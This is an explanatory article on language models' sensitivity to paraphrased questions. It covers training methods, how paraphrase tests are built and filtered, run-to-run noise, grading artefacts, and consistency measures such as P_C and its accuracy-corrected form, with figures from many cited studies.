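# Robustness of Language Models to Paraphrased Inputs and the Effect of Alignment Training

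## What paraphrase robustness is and how language models are trained

Paraphrase robustness is a language model's ability to keep answering a question correctly when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses this to produce text. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, give an example of a failure. They gave a question-answering model a passage saying that the growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe had flattened. The model correctly answered "flattened" to the question "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", but answered "growth" when the question was reworded as "What was going on with subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?"

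That model is far weaker than those in use today, but rewording still affects newer ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. For GPT-4.1, the share of questions on which the result changed with the wording ranged from about 8% for a set of competition mathematics problems to about 30% for a set of obscure factual questions. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the later GPT-5 on questions it had first answered correctly. After a single rewording, it got between 4.5% and 9.9% of them wrong, depending on the test. The rewordings came from a model trained to cause errors, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. By contrast, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that both models' answers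 kept the same meaning across five reformulations of each question about H5N1 bird flu. However, the study used only 15 questions, all on that subject, and answers with a consistent meaning can still be wrong.

Sensitivity to wording matters in practice because people word their requests differently. Faghih and colleagues point out that wording varies with dialect, cultural background and command of the language, so a model that is sensitive to it may serve some users worse than others. This sensitivity also affects how reliable a benchmark is, since a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers and normally has one wording per question. One small model in their study, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on a test of common misconceptions with the original wordings, and 16.9% again when they took its most frequent result across all wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the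 questions, though some of those differences were switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which the study counts separately. The overall score stayed the same because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

### What counts as a paraphrase

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as two pieces of language with the same meaning, whose words and structure may differ. Shared words are a poor guide to whether two sentences are paraphrases. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" are paraphrases with no words in common, while "I went to the party" and "I'll go to the party" differ in meaning despite sharing most of their words. Context can also matter, since "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the club was a nightclub.

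In model testing, a paraphrase is a rewording of an input that keeps its meaning, and so its correct answer. Two questions can have the same answer without being paraphrases. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Louvre?" both have the answer Paris, but they are about different facts, and a model may well answer one correctly and not the other. A question and all its tested rewordings form a paraphrase set.

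Some rewordings of yes/no questions are borderline cases of paraphrase. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reword such questions in four ways: with a synonym, an antonym, a phrase that seeks agreement, and a stronger phrase of that kind. Using a synonym fits the definition. An antonym can turn "Is this safe?" into "Is this dangerous?", so a model that answered yes to the first question has to answer no to the second to stay consistent. A phrase that seeks agreement leaves the question unchanged but adds social pressure, so a changed answer may come mostly from the model's tendency to agree with users rather than from the wording itself.

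### Consistency and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Paraphrase consistency is how far it gives the same answer, or the same correctness, across a paraphrase set. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) define consistency separately from accuracy, so a consistent model can be wrong. They had models fill in the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Wales is ___", each in several wordings. The outputs of BERT-large, the larger version of a model Google released in 2018, include examples of every combination of accuracy and consistency.

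| Case | Fact asked for | Correct answer | Answers to three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | Capital of Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff |
| Consistent and wrong | Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft |
| Inconsistent, right in one wording | Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg |
| Inconsistent and never right | Developer of iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony |

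The model would get a perfect score on Yahoo! Messenger if we checked only whether its answers agreed. Elazar and colleagues make the same point with a dummy strategy that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. This strategy is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

The model's answers in the iCloud row differ, but all three are wrong, so they count as inconsistent if researchers compare the answers themselves and as perfectly consistent if they compare only correctness. Researchers use both definitions, and figures based on one are not comparable with figures based on the other.

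### Changes that are not changes of wording

To measure the effect of wording, a researcher has to keep everything else the same, which casual comparisons rarely do. The blog post *An AI Odyssey Part 2 Prompting Peril* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question, whether a call to OpenAI's programming interface can request more reasoning. ChatGPT told one no and the other yes. The wording may explain the different answers, but so may the instructions saved in each account or the earlier conversation, as the post notes. Chance may also explain them, since chat models usually pick their words partly at random.

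A model also receives a prompt template with each question, the fixed instructions and layout that a tester uses for every question. In 2023 work cited by Faghih and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to the template's format could move accuracy by up to 76 points. Studies vary the question or the template, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can also affect a model's answers. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) tested each wording with eight random orders to remove this effect. On general-knowledge questions in their original wording, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, was right 78.5% of the time, but it was right in all eight orders on only 64.6% of the questions. The wording never changed, and the model always took its most probable next word, so the order of the options must account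 for the difference. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options at the same time would have made some of this difference look like an effect of paraphrase.

Typing errors also preserve meaning, but they change the spelling of words, so a model may have to process a familiar word as a string of unfamiliar fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in Thinking mode by 14.7 points on average, in samples of 100.

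A hostile input is one that somebody has built to make the model fail. It may still be a good paraphrase, but because it was chosen to cause failure, it shows how badly a model can do, while an ordinary paraphrase shows how the model usually does. The rewordings used by Yu and colleagues are close to hostile inputs, even though a second model checked that each one kept the original meaning.

### The first experiments

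Gan and Ng used a neural network to reword questions from SQuAD, a benchmark in which paid workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and every answer is a passage from the paragraph. By 2019, BERT outscored people on SQuAD. Gan and Ng kept the 1,062 rewordings that two human raters both accepted as equal in meaning to the originals. On these, the share of BERT's answers that matched exactly fell from 83.6% to 79.9%, and the share for BiDAF, an older system, fell from 67.8% to 63.8%.

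They also wrote 56 adversarial rewordings by hand, using words that appeared near a wrong answer in the passage. One passage says that *Doctor Who* has been on television since 1963 and, from 2009, in high definition. The model correctly answered 2009 when asked in what year the series began being shown in HDTV, but answered 1963 when asked since what year it had "been televised" in HDTV. BERT fell from 82.1% to 57.1% on this set and BiDAF from 75.0% to 30.4%. The set is small (BERT's fall amounts to 14 questions), but the drop is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the models were partly matching words. Retraining BERT with 25,000 machine-generated paraphrases raised its score on the ordinary rewordings by one point. Retraining it with a similar batch built from words in the passages raised its score on the adversarial ones by 12.5 points. Neither lowered its score on the original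 benchmark by as much as a point.

A change in accuracy can hide how many answers changed. If 50 answers go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, accuracy hardly moves even though 90 answers have changed. Elazar and colleagues instead measured how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a fact. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 types of fact and compared the answers for every pair of wordings, so a fact with n wordings gives n(n−1)/2 comparisons. For the main measure they used the 31 types that allow only one right answer. They also made the task easier by restricting the model to a list of plausible answers. BERT-large gave matching answers in 61.1% of the comparisons. It got 48.1% of facts right in one standard wording, but only 29.5% right in every wording.

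Consistency was higher on facts that BERT-large got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%). Knowledge and consistency therefore tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell whether a more consistent model has become less sensitive to wording or has simply learned more facts.

The same researchers tried to reduce the inconsistency by adding a training objective that pushed the model's predictions for different wordings closer together. In the smaller BERT-base, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% on types of fact left out of the extra training, and accuracy rose slightly. When they dropped the model's ordinary training objective and kept only the new one, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

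### How developers train a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. BERT instead learns to fill in words hidden within a sentence. Neither task explicitly requires the model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

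The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. When these pairs cover many kinds of task, each written as an instruction with a good response, the process is called instruction tuning.

Preference training then uses comparisons between answers, commonly in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one,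 using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. A model trained with both instruction tuning and preference training is an instruct model, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using one.

RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning with a reward. The model produces an output, a scorer rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The score can come from a source other than human preferences, as it did when Yu and colleagues trained their paraphrase writer. A rewording scores zero if a judge model finds that the meaning has changed or, in the second stage of training, if the question-answering model still answers correctly. Otherwise, it gets one point for keeping the meaning, a bonus for differing from other candidates, and one or two more points depending on how wrong the answer was.

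Updating every parameter during this training takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far fewer, which makes it feasible for a researcher with a modest budget to fine-tune a small model. It freezes each large parameter matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to give W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, the setting Choi used, B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

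### Two uses of the word "alignment"

Most writers use "alignment" for the training that makes a model helpful and safe, which in practice means instruction tuning and preference training. This general alignment training does not specifically aim at consistency. Consistency training is further training whose stated aim is to make a model behave the same way on equivalent inputs.

Choi's "paraphrase-aware alignment" is consistency training. He uses supervised fine-tuning, with LoRA, on examples in which the model restates the question before settling on an answer. He lists RLHF among "other alignment techniques" that future work might try. He describes the open models he started with as pre-trained, but the three small ones he fine-tuned were all instruct models that had already been through general alignment training. His before-and-after figures therefore measure what consistency training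 adds to an instruct model. To tell whether general alignment training had already made those models more or less consistent, he would have had to compare each one with its base model.

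## Writing, checking and scoring a paraphrase test

A paraphrase test compares a model's answers to several wordings of the same question. The results can differ for reasons other than sensitivity to wording. A careless rewording may have a different correct answer, a rigid grader may mark a right answer wrong, and a model can give two different answers to the same prompt. Much of the work of building a test is removing or measuring these errors. Faghih and colleagues describe their procedure for *Same Question, Different Answers* in enough detail to follow step by step.

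### Choosing the questions

They drew random subsets of 152 to 1,129 questions from each of four benchmarks. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, GSM8K contains school-level math word problems, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems. All four include reference answers for grading.

The questions should be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. A model that gets nearly every question wrong will get most of them wrong in every wording, so it will look consistent if the test compares only correctness. Llama-3.1 8B answers about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so its results there are weak evidence of how paraphrasing affects it.

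A random subset of a benchmark gives a figure that estimates the result for the whole benchmark. Choi instead kept questions on which a judge model's confidence varied with the wording, so his set should show more inconsistency than the benchmarks it came from. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (2024), took equal numbers of problems from each band of a model's confidence in the right answer, so that they had both easy and hard problems. They then corrected for this uneven sampling by weighting the results to match the distribution of confidence in the full test set.

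### Generating the rewordings

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases. Each prompt told the model not to change the question's meaning, intent or sentiment, and included one cue for how to reword it. Some cues were structural, such as reordering the clauses, switching between active and passive voice, or swapping in safe synonyms. Others set a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

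A common failure is that the generator answers the question instead of rewording it. *VWEN* (2026), a study of small models that paraphrase Vietnamese, reports that the base model did this for 23% of questions, and some fine-tuned versions for 16% to 26%. Versions whose training data included paraphrased questions did it less than 1% of the time. One of these answers passed the study's automatic check and was counted as a successful paraphrase. Refusals are much rarer. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a model reword 53,966 benchmark questions, and it refused 31, mostly because of explicit language or content. They left the answer options in their original order so that only the question changed.

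Each extra rewording of a question adds another chance of failure. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, 84 questions failed when each had one rewording, and 182 failed at least once when each had five. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only between tests with similar numbers of rewordings.

### Rejecting bad rewordings

A rewording can look harmless and still change the correct answer. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) includes an example written by a human annotator. The original question begins "Which film has the director born earlier" and names *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. The annotator's version begins "Who was born first", which changes the correct answer from a film, *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, to its director, Haile Gerima. The study's grader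 checks whether the model's answer contains the reference answer, which is still the film, so a model that correctly replied "Haile Gerima" would get no credit, and the test would record a failure of robustness.

Faghih and colleagues' first filter removes rewordings that are too close to the original. They divide the number of words the two texts share by the length of the shorter text, and keep only rewordings that score below 0.8. Suppose the original is "What is the capital of France?" and "France's" counts as "France". "Which city is France's capital?" shares three of its five words with the original, so it scores 0.6 and is kept. All four words of "What is France's capital?" occur in the original, so it scores 1.0 and is removed, even though it is a good paraphrase. The test therefore leaves out many of the slight rewordings that people often use.

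Two further filters check the meaning. In the first, a model judge, again GPT-4.1-mini, gives a yes or no answer on whether the two questions ask the same thing, carry the same assumptions and could replace each other. In the second, a model trained on natural language inference estimates whether each text follows from the other, and both directions have to score above 0.75. A one-way check could pass a rewording that dropped "red" from "she bought a red car", because the original implies "she bought a car" but not the reverse.

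Five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions, and their verdicts matched the pipeline's on 92.4% of pairs for GSM8K, 94.6% for MATH-500, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA. These percentages do not measure how often the five people agreed with each other.

Even with 92.4% agreement, many paraphrase sets could contain a bad rewording, because the GSM8K questions had 8.4 rewordings each on average. If every disagreement were a bad rewording that the pipeline had let through, and these errors fell at random, about half the sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 0.49). Many changes of meaning don't change the answer, so probably far fewer sets are affected. But a single bad rewording can make a model fail a measure that requires a correct answer to every wording.

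The test also lacked independence, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, judged them and then took the test. Faghih and colleagues checked how much this mattered by requiring GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K rewording as well, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The extra check halved the share of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's result for the original wording differed from its most frequent result across wordings, from 2.66% to 1.35%. For Llama-3 8B, the share fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. Bad rewordings may explain a fair part of the small instability in strong models, but hardly any of the larger instability in weak ones. In a follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), they kept GPT-4.1-mini as the writer but used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges.

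Testers should also not choose rewordings based on how the tested models answer them. For example, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, had Gemini 3.8 Flash write one rewording of each of 285 prompts, and either of two judges could reject a rewording. The researchers repaired none of the rejected ones and used the remaining 262.

### Human and machine paraphrases

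Most recent tests use model-written paraphrases because they are cheap. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether these are a fair substitute for human ones, using 1,000 reasoning problems from four datasets. In one problem, a woman is throwing a bowling ball, and the model has to say whether the ball falling in the gutter makes it more or less likely that she is getting a strike. Paid workers rewrote the key sentences, which produced 7,782 usable paraphrased problems. GPT-3 and a specialised paraphrasing model produced another 7,295. One researcher checked every paraphrase from both sources, and three other people checked a sample of 100 human-written ones, with high agreement.

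They tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on both sets after fine-tuning it for each task. On three of the four datasets, it was more consistent on the machine paraphrases, meaning that it was more often right on both wordings or wrong on both. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in both words and syntax on all four datasets. On the dataset of short stories, for example, the human paraphrases scored 35.3 for difference in words and 26.8 for difference in syntax, compared with 25.0 and 20.3 for the machine ones.

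The comparison between human and model paraphrases is imperfect. The workers saw the whole problem, while the two paraphrasing models received only the sentence to reword. The workers also saw a running score of how many words they had reused, meant to encourage variety, so people rewording a question spontaneously might stay closer to the original. The definition of a paraphrase was also loose enough to allow "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewording of "The man got a discount", which adds information. The human versions were further from the originals in both meaning and form, which may explain some of the extra inconsistency.

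Still, the result suggests that a test built only from machine paraphrases will make models look more robust than they are with real users. Automatic filters probably add to this overestimate. Srikanth and colleagues considered checking their paraphrases with natural language inference models but decided the models were too strict. The machine paraphrases were 3% to 4% more likely than the human ones to pass a two-way entailment check, so a pipeline that uses this check will tend to discard human-like rewordings more often.

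Newer models write better than GPT-3, but not necessarily with more variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared English news text with text from two generations of models and found that the newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of words and grammar than people or the earlier base models. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro and Maloney, 2025) found more variety in ChatGPT-4.5 than in its predecessors, though it still used words differently from human writers. Neither study looked at paraphrases.

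The closest recent replication is by Jang and colleagues. Twelve annotators reworded 600 questions, producing two human versions of each. The researchers compared these with six automatic variants, of which four changed the style or sentence type and two introduced deliberate errors. The systems they tested decide when to search a collection of documents before answering. In one setup, QwQ-32B correctly answered 59.2% of a set of multi-step questions in the original wording, 43.4% in the human rewordings and 45.8% when the questions contained spelling errors. Its answers also differed more from its original answers under human rewording than under any of the four variants of style and sentence type. This is consistent with the 2024 result, but some of the drop must come from rewordings like the one about *Priscilla*, which changed the question. The result also may not hold for a model that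 answers from memory, because a shorter or vaguer question can cause a system that searches to retrieve the wrong document.

### Running the model and finding the noise floor

The tester now gives the model every wording with the same prompt template and settings. Faghih and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

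In practice it often does not. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch's contents can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. A difference of that size matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But if it changes the choice of even one token, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer can change. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between runs at this setting, and that the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

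The noise floor is how often two runs on the same wording disagree. To measure it, the tester runs each wording at least twice and counts how often the results differ, then compares this rate with the rate of disagreement between wordings. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p in one wording and q in another, and that runs are independent. Two runs of the first wording differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each wording differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This third probability exceeds the average of the first two by (p − q)², so the excess measures the effect of wording on accuracy. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the two wordings disagree 50% of the time, with 34 percentage points due to noise and 16 due to wording.

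In their follow-up, Faghih and colleagues compared how often a model's answers differ between wordings with how often they differ when the same wording is repeated. They used four models and about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7, which adds a fair amount of randomness. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed more between wordings than between repeats. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in 6.6% of repeats and in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it gets almost nothing right. At temperature zero, answers differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases between repeats and in up to 16.4% between wordings, though the repeats came from a separate sample of questions.

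Noise also adds up across a paraphrase set. When the same researchers ran the whole GSM8K test a second time at temperature zero, the result changed for only 1.2% to 2.3% of wordings, depending on the model. But each question had about seven wordings, so the share of a question's wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of questions. A tester who reports how many questions had any change across seven wordings therefore needs a noise floor from seven runs of one wording, because a floor from two runs would be far too low.

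### Grading the answers

Grading can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose the reference answer is "Cardiff", and a model replies "Cardiff" to one wording and "It's Cardiff, on the south coast" to another. An exact-match grader will mark the second answer wrong. Likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests, has a similar weakness. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text. If the prompt leads the model to begin with "The answer is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to which option it would pick.

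Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such scoring methods. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual scoring methods with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with likelihood scoring and half a point with the model judge.

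They also checked whether different templates rank the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means every template produces the same ranking.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring method | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
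| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The usual grader for MATH is a set of rules that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and it does as well as the judge. A grader needs to accept every correct answer, and a careful set of rules can do that. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rankings still vary a good deal with the judge. The correlation rises to 0.90 when all seven models are included, probably because the three commercial ones are stronger and easy to place at the top.

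A model judge can also be affected by how its prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts agreed poorly when the researchers reworded the judges' instructions. The tester should at least give the judge the same instructions for every wording of a question. Faghih and colleagues do so, and they use four judges for the factual questions. A grade counts only if at least three judges agree, including both OpenAI models. For the mathematical questions, they convert answers to a standard form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as the same.

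### Instability that survives careful grading

Hua and colleagues' results concern prompt templates, not the wording of the questions. Even across templates, their human check found more instability than the standard deviations suggest. Annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions, with 88% for SimpleQA and only 52% for GPQA Diamond. The paper presents this as high agreement, but the verdict differed under at least one template for about a quarter of the questions. Some of that variation is presumably noise, which accumulates over 12 answers and which the study did not measure.

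Rewording changes results even on questions with numerical answers, where the grader is unlikely to make mistakes. In the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues, which checked paraphrases more strictly, the median model answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly for about 20% of GSM8K questions.

*AtmosCoder-Bench* appears to be a counter-example, but only for overall accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, had models write a short program for each of 436 problems in atmospheric science, and graded the number that the program returned. They wrote five paraphrases of each problem and ran each model configuration through the test three times. After correction for multiple comparisons, no configuration's accuracy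 differed significantly between the original and reworded problems. Writing code may well make a model less dependent on wording, since the program does the arithmetic.

### Failures of format

Sometimes rewording a prompt changes the format of a model's answer but not its decision. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a machine-readable format, with the category, a short quotation from the item and three key phrases. The researchers wrote the instructions in four ways and left the news items unchanged, so this is another test of the template.

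With the original instructions, 94.7% of the replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained readable JSON. With one of the rewordings, only 14.8% did, although the model chose the same category as before for 82.7% of the items. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 98.6% to 31.2% and kept the same category for 94.1%. Mistral-7B-Instruct stayed between 96.0% and 97.5% throughout. Noise cannot explain falls this large. Across three runs of the original instructions, whether the reply contained readable JSON stayed the same for 89.8% of the items with Llama and 98.4% with Qwen.

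Qwen's failures may have a more specific cause, which is that two of the three rewordings leave out the word "list". The original instructions require the key phrases to be "a list", while these two say only that the field must contain three phrases. Qwen failed on both, and in the paper's printed example it wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that make a list in JSON. On the rewording that kept the word, 97.9% of its replies contained readable JSON. Llama's failures do not follow this pattern, so the missing word cannot explain all the failures. But at least some of what the study counts as sensitivity to paraphrase may be a reaction to a missing instruction.

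A grader that reads only well-formed replies would score most of these answers as wrong, and a tester would conclude that the models' answers about the news had changed. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked to state its confidence in its answers. Under one paraphrase, fewer than 80% of its replies on every dataset had a readable confidence figure, which was below the study's threshold. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal made many more of them readable. For a program that needs valid JSON, an unreadable reply is a real failure, whatever answer it contains. The tester should therefore record separately whether the software could read each reply and whether the answer in it was right.

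## Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Once the tester has graded the answers, the results form a grid with one row per question and one column per wording. Suppose a model answers 10 questions in 5 wordings each and gets 40 of the 50 answers right. Srikanth and colleagues use grids like this one to show how much an accuracy of 80% can hide. Here are three ways the 40 right answers could fall:

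- **Fixed:** eight questions are right in all five wordings, and two are wrong in all five.
- **Scattered:** every question is right in four wordings and wrong in one.
- **Mixed:** six questions are right in all five wordings, two in three wordings, and two in two wordings.

Wording makes no difference in the fixed grid, while every question in the scattered grid has a wording that fails. Yet all three grids can have exactly eight right answers in every column, and then any measure that compares overall scores shows no effect of wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses one such measure for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. It defines prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. All three grids would score 1, and the spread between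 the best and worst wordings, another common measure, would be zero. Measuring consistency therefore requires comparing the answers within each row.

### Agreement between answers

Pairwise answer agreement is the chance that two different wordings of a question get the same answer. If a question has n wordings and n_c of them get answer c, its agreement is

Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / n(n − 1),

where the sum runs over the different answers. A model that says "Cardiff" to four wordings and "Swansea" to one scores (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. The score for a test is the average over its questions. Elazar and colleagues used this measure, and so does *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a study of how to train models to resist changes in their prompts.

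Pairwise agreement can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so a tester can use it on unlabelled questions. But a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* also reports a measure of performance. Pairwise agreement also counts different answers as inconsistent when a question has several right answers. In Elazar and colleagues' example, a model asked which country borders Greece is right both times if it answers Albania to one wording and Bulgaria to another.

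Faghih and colleagues compared models' answers, and whether they were correct, across different wordings of the school-level math problems in GSM8K. For the smallest Qwen-3 model, the answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a problem differed in correctness 23% of the time and in value 42% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 8% and 10%. Most of the difference between the models arises because the weaker one gives more wrong answers, and wrong answers can differ from each other.

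### Agreement in correctness

P_C is the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same question both right or both wrong. Srikanth and colleagues introduced it to estimate how likely a model would be to get the same credit on a test question if someone had worded it differently.

Let t be the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly. If we pick two wordings at random, the chance that both are right is t², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − t)². Adding these and averaging over questions (written E) gives

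P_C = E[t² + (1 − t)²].

Multiplying out the bracket gives 1 − 2t + 2t², which is 1 − 2t(1 − t), so

P_C = 1 − 2E[t(1 − t)].

The product t(1 − t) is zero when the model answers every wording of a question correctly or every wording incorrectly, and largest when it answers half of them correctly. In the fixed grid, the product is zero for every question, so P_C is 1. In the scattered grid, t is 4/5 for every question, so P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68. In the mixed grid, the product is zero for six questions and 0.24 for the other four. Its average is 0.096, so P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.808.

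### Why accurate models score well

A model that is nearly always right has few errors to be inconsistent with. To see how much this matters, write A for accuracy, which is the average of t. The average of t² equals A² plus the variance of t, so

E[t(1 − t)] = A − A² − Var(t) = A(1 − A) − Var(t).

A variance can't be negative, so E[t(1 − t)] is at most A(1 − A), and P_C can't fall below

1 − 2A(1 − A).

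P_C reaches this floor when every question has the same t, as in the scattered grid. The floor is 0.905 at 95% accuracy and 0.52 at 60%. A model with 95% accuracy therefore scores 0.905 even if its errors fall on wordings at random, but a model with 60% accuracy can match that only if its results hardly depend on the wording.

The same problem arises whenever researchers compare two sets of right and wrong answers. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, points out that two observers who are each 95% accurate and answer independently will still be both right or both wrong 90.5% of the time.

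Several published measures are equivalent to P_C and have the same floor. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent succeeds consistently on repeated attempts at a task. Their score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. This equals 2P_C − 1, with repeated runs in place of wordings. The score can't fall below (2A − 1)², although they describe their measures as independent of raw accuracy. That minimum is 0.81 for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and 0.04 for one that succeeds 60% of the time.

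Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measure sensitivity as the average difference in correctness between pairs of prompts, which is one minus P_C, and generally treat a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. They tested 12 prompt templates per question. With that many, a model at 96% accuracy can't score above 0.084, so it counts as highly robust however its errors are distributed. They also found that sensitivity fell roughly linearly as performance rose on three of their four benchmarks, but some of that relationship is built into the measure.

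### Correcting for accuracy

Accuracy-corrected consistency rescales P_C so that 0 is the floor and 1 is perfect consistency:

(P_C − floor) / (1 − floor).

For the mixed grid, this is (0.808 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.4. The fixed grid gets 1 and the scattered grid gets 0, so the scores now span the whole scale.

The corrected score also has a direct meaning in terms of variance. If we score each answer 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance of all the scores in the grid is A(1 − A). Rearranging the equation for E[t(1 − t)] splits this total in two:

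A(1 − A) = E[t(1 − t)] + Var(t).

Here E[t(1 − t)] is the variance among wordings of the same question, and Var(t) is the variance between questions, which differ in difficulty. Srikanth and colleagues divide the first by the total variance and call the result the proportion of variance attributable to paraphrasing. Since P_C minus its floor is 2Var(t), and one minus the floor is 2A(1 − A), the corrected score is Var(t)/[A(1 − A)], which equals one minus that proportion. In the mixed grid, wording accounts for 0.096 of a total variance of 0.16, or 60%, so the corrected score is 0.4.

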